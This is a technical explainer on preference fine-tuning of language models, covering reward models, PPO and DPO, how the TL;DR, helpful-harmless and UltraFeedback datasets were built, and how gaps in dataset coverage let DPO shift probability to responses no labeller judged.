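# Fine-tuning language models on static preference datasets: gaps in coverage, effects on generalisation, and the use of fresh data

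## How preference fine-tuning works and what a static dataset contains

In preference fine-tuning, developers adjust a language model's behaviour using comparisons between responses. Before this stage, they pretrain the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, and then usually train it on instructions paired with good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model can follow instructions, but its training so far contains little about which of two passable answers people would prefer. Comparisons supply that information, and their basic unit is the preference pair: a prompt, two responses to it, and a label showing which response is better. Practitioners call the better response "chosen" and the other "rejected".

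A static dataset is a set of preference pairs collected before training and kept unchanged throughout it. Its weakness is that it holds no direct information about responses, tasks and people outside it, and a model in use will produce many responses that no labeller judged. The model's behaviour in those cases depends on how the training method uses the pairs to change the model.

### One pair, from prompt to label

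In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. In one published example, the prompt is a post from a pet forum by someone whose dogs have fleas. The usual treatments have failed and a drug called Comfortis has worked, but the writer worries about its side effects. One of the models produced two summaries of the post. Summary A lists Comfortis among the products that fleas now resist, which contradicts the post. Summary B describes Comfortis as no long-term solution and includes a request for other owners' experience.

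A hired labeller then compares the two summaries. In this project, labellers first wrote down what each summary seemed to mean without seeing the post, then read the post and recorded on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. Training used only which summary they preferred. If the labeller picks B, the dataset gains one record, usually written $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen response (here B) and $y_l$ is the rejected response (here A). The record doesn't include the reason for the choice or any information about a third summary the model might have written.

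### From comparisons to a reward model

The standard way to get from such records to a numerical score is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that people also use to rate players from the results of matches. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that the probability of a labeller preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(\Delta^*), \qquad \Delta^* = r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2),$$

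where $\Delta^*$ is the lead of $y_1$ over $y_2$ in hidden reward and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Labels are therefore noisy by assumption. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so adding the same amount to every response to a prompt changes nothing. The model also rules out circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

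Nobody can observe $r^*$, so developers train a second network, the reward model $r_\phi$, to estimate it. Stiennon and colleagues took their supervised model and added a layer that outputs a single number for a post and a summary. They then fitted it by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log\sigma(\Delta_\phi)\big], \qquad \Delta_\phi = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l),$$

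where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it, $\Delta_\phi$ is the chosen response's lead in estimated reward, and $\phi$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the reward model gives to the label the human actually chose. If it scores B one point above A, the loss on the flea pair is 0.31. If it scores A one point above B, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the labeller's order.

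### Optimising the policy against the reward

The model that developers want to improve is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it produces response $y$ to prompt $x$. Training starts from a frozen copy, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the supervised model. The goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

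The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and the positive number $\beta$ sets its strength. The penalty uses the reverse KL divergence, which is the average of $\log[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ over responses that the policy generates. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that measuring this divergence therefore requires fresh samples from the current policy, not old responses from a fixed dataset.

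Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it discourages outputs too different from those the reward model was trained on. The second reason implies that a reward model is reliable only on outputs similar to its training data.

The maximisation usually uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty, and a deliberately small update raises or lowers the probability of that response. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected reward, and the update depends on whether the actual reward is above or below that estimate. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a later algorithm, drops the value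 function. Instead, it samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average.

This two-stage pipeline, a reward model followed by reinforcement learning, is the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It takes a lot of compute because, with PPO, a developer has to run the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value function together while generating text. The reinforcement learning for Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days.

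### Deriving direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model or generate text during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives it from the objective above in a few steps.

The first step is to solve the objective exactly for an arbitrary reward $r$. For a single prompt, one can rewrite it as

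$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

with

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

$Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. This policy takes each response's probability under the reference policy, multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. The formula is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response.

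The second step turns the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Next, put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. That model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt, so the awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears twice and cancels. What remains is the probability of a human preference written entirely in terms of policies. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with the trainable $\pi_\theta$ turns the first term of the reward into the implicit reward, written $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$. To calculate it, one divides the response's probability under $\pi_\theta$ by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, takes the logarithm and multiplies by $\beta$. Fitting the implicit reward to the dataset, just as one fits a reward model, gives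 the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log\sigma(m_\theta)\big], \qquad m_\theta = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l).$$

Here $m_\theta$ is the margin between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. A response's implicit reward is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if training has made it less likely.

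Take the flea pair again, with $\beta = 0.1$ and invented but plausible log-probabilities. At the start the policy equals the reference policy, both implicit rewards are zero, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. After some training the numbers might look like this:

| Summary | Log-probability, reference policy | Log-probability, trained policy | Difference | Implicit reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
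| B (chosen) | −42.0 | −41.0 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| A (rejected) | −40.0 | −44.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |

The margin between the implicit rewards is 0.5, $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.62, and the loss has fallen to 0.474. The probabilities have already changed a lot: B is 2.7 times as likely as before and A about 55 times less likely. Yet the policy's implied chance that a labeller prefers B is only 62%. For an implied chance of 90%, the two differences would have to be 22 units apart instead of 5. A small $\beta$ thus lets the policy move far from the reference policy, and even requires this for a low loss.

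Each update pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. In the example, this weight falls from 0.05 to 0.038 as the model comes to rank the two responses correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting. Because the loss depends only on the margin between the two responses, it can fall even while both become less likely, which matters a good deal for how DPO behaves outside the data.

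The derivation of DPO shows that it shares an optimum with RLHF when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data determine the reward of every relevant response. A finite set of pairs doesn't determine all of those rewards. PPO at least scores the policy's new responses and penalises their distance from the reference policy, whereas the DPO loss evaluates only the two responses in each record.

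### How three well-known datasets were made

Three datasets recur in this research. Stiennon and colleagues published the Reddit comparisons, often called TL;DR after the abbreviation Reddit users put before a summary. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) presents a larger dataset built without human labellers.

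| Dataset | Size | Source of prompts | Source of responses | Labeller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TL;DR | 64,832 comparisons | Reddit posts | OpenAI summarisation models and the posters' own summaries | Hired people |
| Helpful and harmless | About 140,000 static comparisons and 22,000 gathered online | Crowdworkers in live conversation | Mostly Anthropic models with 52 billion parameters | The same crowdworkers |
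| UltraFeedback | 340,025 pairs on 63,967 instructions | Six public instruction datasets | 17 commercial and open models | GPT-4 |

The TL;DR dataset is a mix of comparisons that OpenAI collected in batches over the life of the project, sampling from whichever models seemed useful at the time. Based on Stiennon and colleagues' counts for each source, about 44% of the comparisons are between a Reddit user's own summary and a model's, and about 23% include a summary from a policy already trained with reinforcement learning. Most comparisons received a single label. Labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time across the training data, so a model that perfectly predicted one labeller's choices would still often disagree with another labeller.

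Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote the prompts as well as the labels. Each chatted with a model, saw two replies at every turn, and picked one to continue with. In the helpfulness task they picked the better reply. In the harmlessness task they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so those conversations tend to become more harmful as they go on. Bai and colleagues came to think that having workers pick the more harmful reply was unhelpful for training. The static part of the dataset has two sets of comparisons. The first contains 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons from an early model trained to imitate a prompted assistant. The second contains 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons from a system that drafted several replies, most often 16, and selected among them with a preference model. A conversation typically yielded about four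 comparisons, so the dataset has far fewer independent conversations than comparisons. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

For UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues drew four models at random from a pool of 17 for each instruction, giving 255,864 responses. They added varied guiding principles to the models' prompts to make the responses differ more. GPT-4 then received all four responses together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with written reasons. Comparing the scores of two responses gives a preference pair. GPT-4 was also in the pool, so it scored some of its own responses.

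### Human labels and AI labels

As the last column of that table shows, preference labels can come from people or from models, and this affects how one should read much of the literature. TL;DR and the helpful and harmless data record human choices, while UltraFeedback records GPT-4's. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, people labelled helpfulness and a model working from written principles labelled harmlessness. Lambert (2025) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook revised in November 2026, that most popular datasets for DPO and its relatives now carry AI labels. Some recent datasets take the chosen response from a large model and the rejected one from a small model, without any judge comparing them. Leading companies, however, still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

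AI labels agree with human ones to a degree. A reward model that Cui and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback alone predicted the human choice in 66.8% of OpenAI's summary comparisons, while the human labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. But an AI judge makes systematic errors that a group of human labellers may not. Lambert notes that models such as GPT-4 favour long answers and answers that resemble their own.

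Some experiments are further removed from human judgement. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) relabelled UltraFeedback's responses with PairRM, a model that ranks responses, and treated its rankings as the ground truth. This is sensible for comparing algorithms, since every dataset then follows the same standard. However, a gain in such an experiment is an improvement as measured by PairRM, and people may not see the same improvement.

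### Offline or online, on-policy or off-policy, fresh responses or fresh labels

Papers use these words loosely, and arguments about static data often turn on them.

"Offline" and "online" describe when responses are generated. In offline training, all responses exist before training begins. In online training, the policy generates new ones at every step, and semi-online training refreshes them at intervals. "On-policy" and "off-policy" describe the source of the responses. On-policy responses come from the model in training or a very recent version of it, and all others are off-policy. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates timing from source in this way, but *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) treats on-policy and off-policy as subdivisions of online methods. That leaves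 no name for a common case, in which a developer samples pairs of responses from the reference policy once, has them labelled, and runs DPO on them. This training is offline, but the data are on-policy at the first step and become less so as the policy changes.

Fresh responses also need to be distinguished from fresh labels. PPO with a fixed reward model uses fresh responses throughout but no fresh labels, because the reward model's scores derive entirely from the original pairs. Song and colleagues use fresh responses only to estimate the KL penalty and do not score them. Anthropic's online data include both fresh responses and fresh labels, because Bai and colleagues gave crowdworkers updated models roughly every week for about five weeks and collected new choices between the models' replies. Someone else can then use those 22,000 comparisons as a static dataset.

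The word "online" therefore covers quite different amounts of new information. In Bai and colleagues' work, it includes new human judgments. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the online policy learns from its own samples, but the model that ranks them is trained on the same static pairs that the offline policy receives. The online and offline algorithms share a loss function and differ only in where the responses come from. Stiennon and colleagues call their collection "offline", although they alternated between labelling large batches and retraining, which the definitions here would class as semi-online.

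### Why developers keep using static data

The most obvious reason to reuse a preference dataset is cost. The TL;DR labels took thousands of hours of paid work, and a public dataset lets others use such labels without paying for new ones. Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO with this reuse in mind. Ideally, both responses in a pair are sampled from the reference policy, but they expected people to use existing pairs instead. When the model that generated those pairs is unavailable, they recommend first training the reference policy on the chosen responses. This reduces the mismatch between the reference policy and the model that generated the data, but doesn't remove it.

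Fixed responses also reduce the computation needed. A developer can calculate the reference policy's log-probabilities once, store them, and remove that model from memory, which Lambert says halves peak memory use. The developer also doesn't have to run a reward model or generate text during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with simpler code and more stable training. The training is more stable partly because the data do not change when the policy does.

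The same property helps research, because two teams can train on identical pairs and attribute a difference in results to the method. A team can also change the data while keeping the method fixed. Lambert considers that kind of quick iteration a main reason why developers of leading models still use DPO-style methods, even though these methods performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several controlled comparisons.

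## What coverage means and how it is measured

Coverage compares the distribution that produced a dataset's responses with the distribution of responses that matters, usually the one a trained policy produces or ought to produce. Let $\mu(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the data source gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. For a policy $\pi$, the density ratio is

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

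A ratio of 1 means that the policy generates the response as often as the data source does. At a ratio of 90, the policy generates it 90 times as often, so labels on that response are scarce relative to how often the policy generates it. Much of the theory assumes that the data source is the reference policy, in which case the logarithm of this ratio is the one that appears in the KL penalty and in DPO's implicit reward.

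### How the ratio magnifies reward errors

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses.

| Response | Data source | Desired policy | Density ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Second | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.90 | 90 |

A dataset of 1,000 pairs from this source contains 2,000 responses, and only about 20 of them are the third response. About 406 pairs compare the first response with the second. More than half of the pairs contain two identical responses and so provide no information about preferences, though such pairs are rare with real text. The labels therefore carry the least information about the third response, which the desired policy gives nine times out of ten.

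Now suppose that a reward model scores the first two responses correctly and the third one point too high. Twenty noisy labels leave room for an error of that size. On the data source's own responses, the mean squared error is 0.01, and the reward model looks excellent. On the desired policy's responses it is 0.90. The general rule, writing $e(y)$ for the reward error on response $y$, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[e(y)^2] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,e(y)^2\Big] \le \max_y \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[e(y)^2].$$

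The example reaches this limit exactly because all of the error is on the response with the largest ratio. Song and colleagues prove guarantees for DPO and for reinforcement learning that include a factor of this kind, multiplied by the root-mean-square error on the data.

Poor coverage also increases the number of labelled pairs needed. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that in the worst case, any method limited to pairs from the starting policy has an expected error at least proportional to its coverage coefficient divided by the number of pairs. If that coefficient is ten times larger, the method needs roughly ten times as many pairs to reach the same error.

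### Four conditions, strongest first

Theorists use four main conditions on a data source. Adding a fourth response to the example shows how they differ. This response is a string of gibberish that the data source produces with probability $10^{-40}$ and the desired policy never produces.

| Condition | What the data source must produce often enough | Factor on squared error, three responses | With the gibberish added |
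| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global coverage | Every possible response | 100 | $10^{40}$ |
| KL-ball coverage | Whatever any policy within a set KL divergence might write | 90 | About $4\times10^{38}$ |
| Best-policy coverage | Whatever the best policy tends to write | 90 | 90 |
| Feature coverage | Enough variety in the features that determine reward | About 6 | About 6 |

Global coverage requires one constant $C$ to bound the density ratio for every policy, prompt and response. For each possible response to a prompt, some policy always gives that response, so the data source must give it a probability of at least $1/C$.

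This is not achievable for long text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{249}$ possible summaries of 53 tokens, the maximum length in Song and colleagues' summarisation experiments. At least one of them must have a probability of $10^{-249}$ or less, so $C$ is at least $10^{249}$. Almost all of these strings are gibberish, but a static dataset of good and mediocre answers has no labels marking gibberish as worse. Ordinary sampling settings can even make the ratio infinite. The experiments in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* sampled from only the 50 most likely tokens at each step, so any response with a token outside that set could not enter the data. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that a dataset fixed in advance can hardly provide enough coverage for state-of-the-art models.

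KL-ball coverage is a weaker condition, which requires the bound to hold only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy stays within some limit. This suits methods that penalise that divergence, but the limit can still admit policies with very large ratios. In the example, with the data source as the reference policy, the desired policy has a divergence of 3.83, so the limit must be at least 3.83 to include it. That limit also admits a policy that copies the data source 95.6% of the time and writes gibberish the other 4.4%.

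This policy has a density ratio of about $4\times10^{38}$ on the gibberish, but KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio. The logarithm is 89, which adds less than 4 to the average at a weight of 4.4%. Song and colleagues calculate that, in general, a policy with divergence $\varepsilon$ can have a ratio of about $\exp(\varepsilon/\pi(y\mid x))$, which becomes very large for responses that the policy rarely generates.

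A limit on KL divergence does restrict how often such responses appear. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) define the coverage profile as the probability, over responses from the distribution of interest, that the density ratio is at least $N$. They prove that this probability is at most the KL divergence divided by $\ln N - 1$. For the gibberish, this bound is 4.4%, so the example is about as bad as the divergence allows. Chen and colleagues study pretraining, where the density ratio is the training text's distribution divided by the model's, but the mathematics is the same. When they trained models on a graph-reasoning task, KL divergence improved steadily while coverage sometimes got worse. The final divergence also grew in proportion to sequence length, but the coverage profile did not. A KL figure from short summaries is therefore a poor guide to what counts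 as a large divergence for long answers.

Divergences from the reference policy are large in practice. Song and colleagues measured 44.9 for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on the TL;DR data, and 69.0 for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The lower figure means that the trained policy's probability for a summary is typically about $3\times10^{19}$ times the reference policy's (a geometric mean over the trained policy's own summaries). Over 53 tokens, that is an average factor of only 2.3 per token. The corresponding ratios to the mixed sources of the TL;DR data are unknown.

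Best-policy coverage, also called single-policy concentrability, requires the data to cover only the best policy. The responses that policy would give must appear often in the data, but bad responses it would never give can be missing. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2025) measures this coverage with the average ratio $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)]$ instead of the maximum, which gives 81 in the example instead of 90. A method whose guarantee needs only best-policy coverage can compete with any policy that the data cover well. If the third response were missing from the data, the guarantee would still apply to policies that choose between the first two. To get such a guarantee, a method generally has to penalise uncertain responses, which standard DPO doesn't do.

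Even this condition can be hard to meet in long text if the best policy uses only particular wordings. A policy that doubles the probability of each of 53 tokens has a ratio of $2^{53}$, or about $9\times10^{15}$. Coverage looks much better when many wordings are equally good. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines response coverage as the expected number of samples a model needs to produce any optimal response, averaged over prompts. If only the third response is optimal, response coverage is 100, and 100 samples would still miss that response 37% of the time. But if a thousand phrasings of a correct answer each have a probability of 0.0001, the model needs only about ten samples on average to produce one of them.

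### Feature coverage and generalisation

The first three conditions treat each response as unrelated to all others. If that were true, learning from preference data would not work, because nearly every long response a model writes is new. Training works because a label on one response also changes the scores of similar responses.

Feature coverage takes into account what a learner can infer about responses missing from the data. A feature map turns each response into a list of numbers, and the simplest theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. In an example from Song and colleagues, three responses have the features $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$, and the data contain only the first two. Suppose the labels show that the second response has a reward one point higher than the first. Going from the second response to the third changes the features by the same amount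 as going from the first to the second, so a learner can infer, without any labels on the third response, that its reward is one point higher than the second's.

In the running example, the 406 comparisons between the first and second responses now also help estimate the third's score. The learner has to estimate only one number, the reward gained per step, and an error in it has a larger effect on the predicted reward difference when two responses are further apart. The mean squared distance is 0.47 squared steps between two responses from the data source, and 2.83 between a response from the desired policy and one from the data source. Squared error therefore grows by a factor of six, compared with the factor of up to 90 allowed by the density ratio.

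Kim and colleagues define feature coverage through the covariance of the features. Their coefficient is the smallest $C$ for which, in every direction of feature space, the variance of the policy's responses is at most $C$ times the variance of the data source's responses. They show that it never exceeds the largest density ratio and may be far smaller. In the example it is just under 1, because the two distributions are about equally spread around their own averages. The coefficient does not measure the shift between those averages, so the factor of six is the fairer figure here.

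A simulation by Song and colleagues shows how learning about responses missing from the data depends on shared features. They gave 100 responses 16 features each and generated 10,000 preference pairs from 50 of the responses. Both DPO and an online reinforcement learning method raised the probability of the best response, which was absent from the data. They then removed the features, treated 500 responses as unrelated, and trained DPO on pairs from half of them. The average probability of the other half rose, although the data contained no information about their quality.

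The first simulation was designed to be a favourable case, with a reward that was a weighted sum of the features. Human preferences may not have this form. If labellers like longer answers only up to a point, a reward model trained only on short answers may learn that longer is better and score longer answers higher well past that point. A language model also learns its features during training, so there is no fixed list of features against which to check coverage.

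### Gaps in responses, prompts and people

The density ratio above concerns responses to a given prompt. A dataset can also lack the prompts that users send, or the judgments of the people the model will serve.

Gaps in prompt coverage and response coverage multiply. Suppose that medical questions make up 10% of a model's use but 0.1% of its preference data. The ratio of their share in use to their share in the data is 100. If the ratio for a response to one of these questions is 90, the combined ratio is 9,000. Most theoretical analyses assume that prompts in use follow the same distribution as prompts in the data, so they leave out this effect.

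Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, offer some evidence that prompt gaps matter. They trained reward models on four public datasets and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models that includes chat, reasoning and safety tasks. For most datasets and tasks, adding more data from the same source didn't help, and it sometimes hurt. UltraFeedback was best for chat at every sample size, Anthropic's helpful and harmless data was best for reasoning, and PKU-SafeRLHF was best for safety. Ten thousand examples from PKU-SafeRLHF outperformed 140,000 from Anthropic's data. These datasets also differ in their responses and labellers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of prompts. The lack of improvement from adding more data from the same source is a clearer sign that the source was missing something.

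Adding more responses cannot close a gap in the people covered. The Bradley–Terry model assumes one reward function for everyone. If 70% of labellers prefer response A and 30% prefer B, the fitted reward puts A ahead by 0.85 points for every user, including those who would have chosen B, even if both responses appear in the data thousands of times. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* separates variety among annotators from variety among candidate responses, and its experiments address only the latter. To fill a gap in people, a developer needs judgments from those people and a method that doesn't average them with everyone else's.

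### Estimating coverage in practice

Developers can rarely calculate a density ratio for a real dataset, because they don't know the denominator. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of UltraFeedback, where outsiders can't look up the probability that GPT-4, one of its sources, gave to a response. No such probability exists for the summaries that Reddit users wrote themselves. Chen and colleagues note one exception, when the data come from a teacher model whose probabilities are available. Even then, a sample of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of missing a type of output that the policy produces once in a thousand.

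The easiest proxy for coverage is the log-probability that the policy assigns to responses in the dataset. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* reports a test of this kind on 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with two responses from the policy and two from the dataset for each prompt. Depending on the model and its stage of training, the policy assigned a higher probability to its own response in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons. This suggests that policies mostly generate responses unlike those in the dataset, but part of the gap comes from the sampling settings, which favoured likely tokens.

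A more basic problem is that this test uses the dataset's responses, whereas coverage concerns the policy's. Suppose a policy copies the data source nine times out of ten and writes gibberish the tenth time. The log-probability of each ordinary dataset response falls by only about 0.1, so the test would barely detect the gibberish.

The same work also measures diversity within pairs by averaging the difference in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses. During training, this average fluctuated widely for UltraFeedback's pairs and stayed near zero for pairs in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote both responses. It is a crude measure of diversity because large positive and negative differences cancel out, and two equally likely responses can have nothing in common.

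Embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, can be used to compare responses without calculating their probabilities. Shen and colleagues embedded both responses in each pair and calculated their cosine similarity. Anthropic's helpful and harmless data had many more near-identical pairs than UltraFeedback, as one would expect because its responses came from a single family of models. Shen and colleagues then trained reward models only on pairs with a similarity below 0.8 and compared them with models trained on random samples of the same size. The dissimilar pairs often helped a 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more. The tests used held-out pairs from the same datasets, so they don't show whether diversity helps on new kinds of response. Embedding diversity also doesn't take the policy into account, so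 a varied dataset can still lack the kinds of response a particular policy writes. General-purpose embeddings may also miss the detail that decides a preference. For example, two summaries that disagree only on whether a flea drug worked would probably have very similar embeddings.

Feature covariance does take the policy into account. A developer could run the dataset's responses and the policy's responses through the same network, use its internal representations as features, and compare how much each set varies in every direction. This requires only samples, so it would also work for GPT-4's responses. But Kim and colleagues use feature covariance in proofs, not as a diagnostic. The result depends on which representations the developer picks, and the covariance can look adequate even when it misses a rare kind of response that is judged badly. With thousands of dimensions, estimating the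 covariance also takes very many samples.

When answers can be checked, as in mathematics, a developer can measure response coverage directly by sampling a model repeatedly and counting how often it succeeds. Open-ended requests have no such check, so the developer has to use a reward model to identify good samples, and its errors are likely to be largest where its training data had poor coverage.

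## What DPO does to responses the data do not contain

DPO changes the probabilities of responses that are missing from its pairs, even though it never scores them. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt must add up to one, and the model computes them with the same parameters, so an update aimed at two responses also changes the probabilities of others.

### Different policies with the same loss

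Because the DPO loss depends only on margins, many different policies can have the same loss. Suppose training halves the probability of every response in the dataset. Every log-ratio to the reference policy falls by the same amount, so the margins and the loss don't change. The lost probability must go to responses outside the dataset, and the loss doesn't depend on which ones receive it. *C2-DPO* (2025) makes the same point by noting that each pair has two probabilities to learn, but minimising the loss gives only one equation, which still holds as both probabilities shrink to zero.

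Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and only A and B are in the dataset. A and B have equal reward, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, which leaves zero for C. Labellers pick A half of the time, so the best policy is the reference policy.

| Response | Reference policy | Leaked policy | Log-ratio | Implicit reward at β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
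| A | 0.5 | 0.184 | −1 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.184 | −1 | −0.1 |
| C | 0 | 0.632 | Infinite | Infinite |

Both policies have an expected loss of 0.693, the lowest possible with evenly split labels, but the leaked policy produces C, which no labeller has judged, 63% of the time. Its implicit rewards for A and B are too low by only 0.1. If the implicit rewards of all covered responses are too low by $e$, the leaked probability is $1-\exp(-e/\beta)$. An error of 0.1 therefore leaks 10% of the probability at $\beta = 1$, 63% at $\beta = 0.1$, and 86% at $\beta = 0.05$, the value Song and colleagues used in their DPO runs.

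Real language models give every string some probability, so suppose the reference policy gives C a probability of $10^{-40}$ and divides the rest between A and B. The leaked policy still has the same loss on pairs of A and B. Its implicit reward for C is now about 9.2 points, which is badly wrong if C is gibberish. But the mean squared error over the reference policy's responses is still 0.01, because C is so rare among them. The reverse KL divergence is now 57.6 instead of infinite, which lowers the objective that DPO is meant to optimise by 5.8 reward points. The DPO-trained summarisers of Song and colleagues had divergences of similar size, but these came from modest shifts on many tokens, so they aren't evidence that the summarisers wrote gibberish.

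The KL penalty in the original objective ought to prevent this, but *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) explains why it may not. The paper proves that a different objective, which applies the penalty only to responses in the dataset, leads to the same DPO loss. This partial penalty is lowest for a covered response when the ratio of its new to old probability is $1/e$, or 0.368, instead of 1. If A, B and C have equal learned rewards, the best policy is then the leaked policy in the table. In general, every response in the data falls to at most 0.368 of its reference probability at the optimum if some response outside the data has at least as high a learned reward. This condition is easy to meet when the data contain two responses and all other text is outside them. However, the result describes the optimum of the partial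 objective, and training may not reach it.

### What the theorems establish

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, April 2024) gave an early example of leakage. It has the same three responses, but a single label that prefers A to B. Any policy that never produces B minimises the DPO loss, including one that produces A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time. PPO with an exact KL penalty can't produce that policy, because the reference policy gives C zero probability. Xu and colleagues concluded that every policy obtainable from a reward model and PPO also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO can't reach some of the policies that minimise it.

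Song and colleagues considered this example too easy. Labels that always favour A imply an infinite reward difference under the Bradley–Terry model, and the example also lets the implicit reward be arbitrarily wrong. Their own analysis keeps true rewards bounded and assumes that, on the reference policy's responses, the implicit reward has a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$, once one adds the constant that DPO leaves out. They judge a policy by its value $J(\pi)$, which is its true average reward minus the usual KL penalty, and prove two results:

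- If the reference policy lacks global coverage, some policy satisfies the error condition and still has $J(\pi) = -\infty$.
- If global coverage holds with constant $C$, every policy that satisfies the error condition has a value within a small multiple of $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the best possible.

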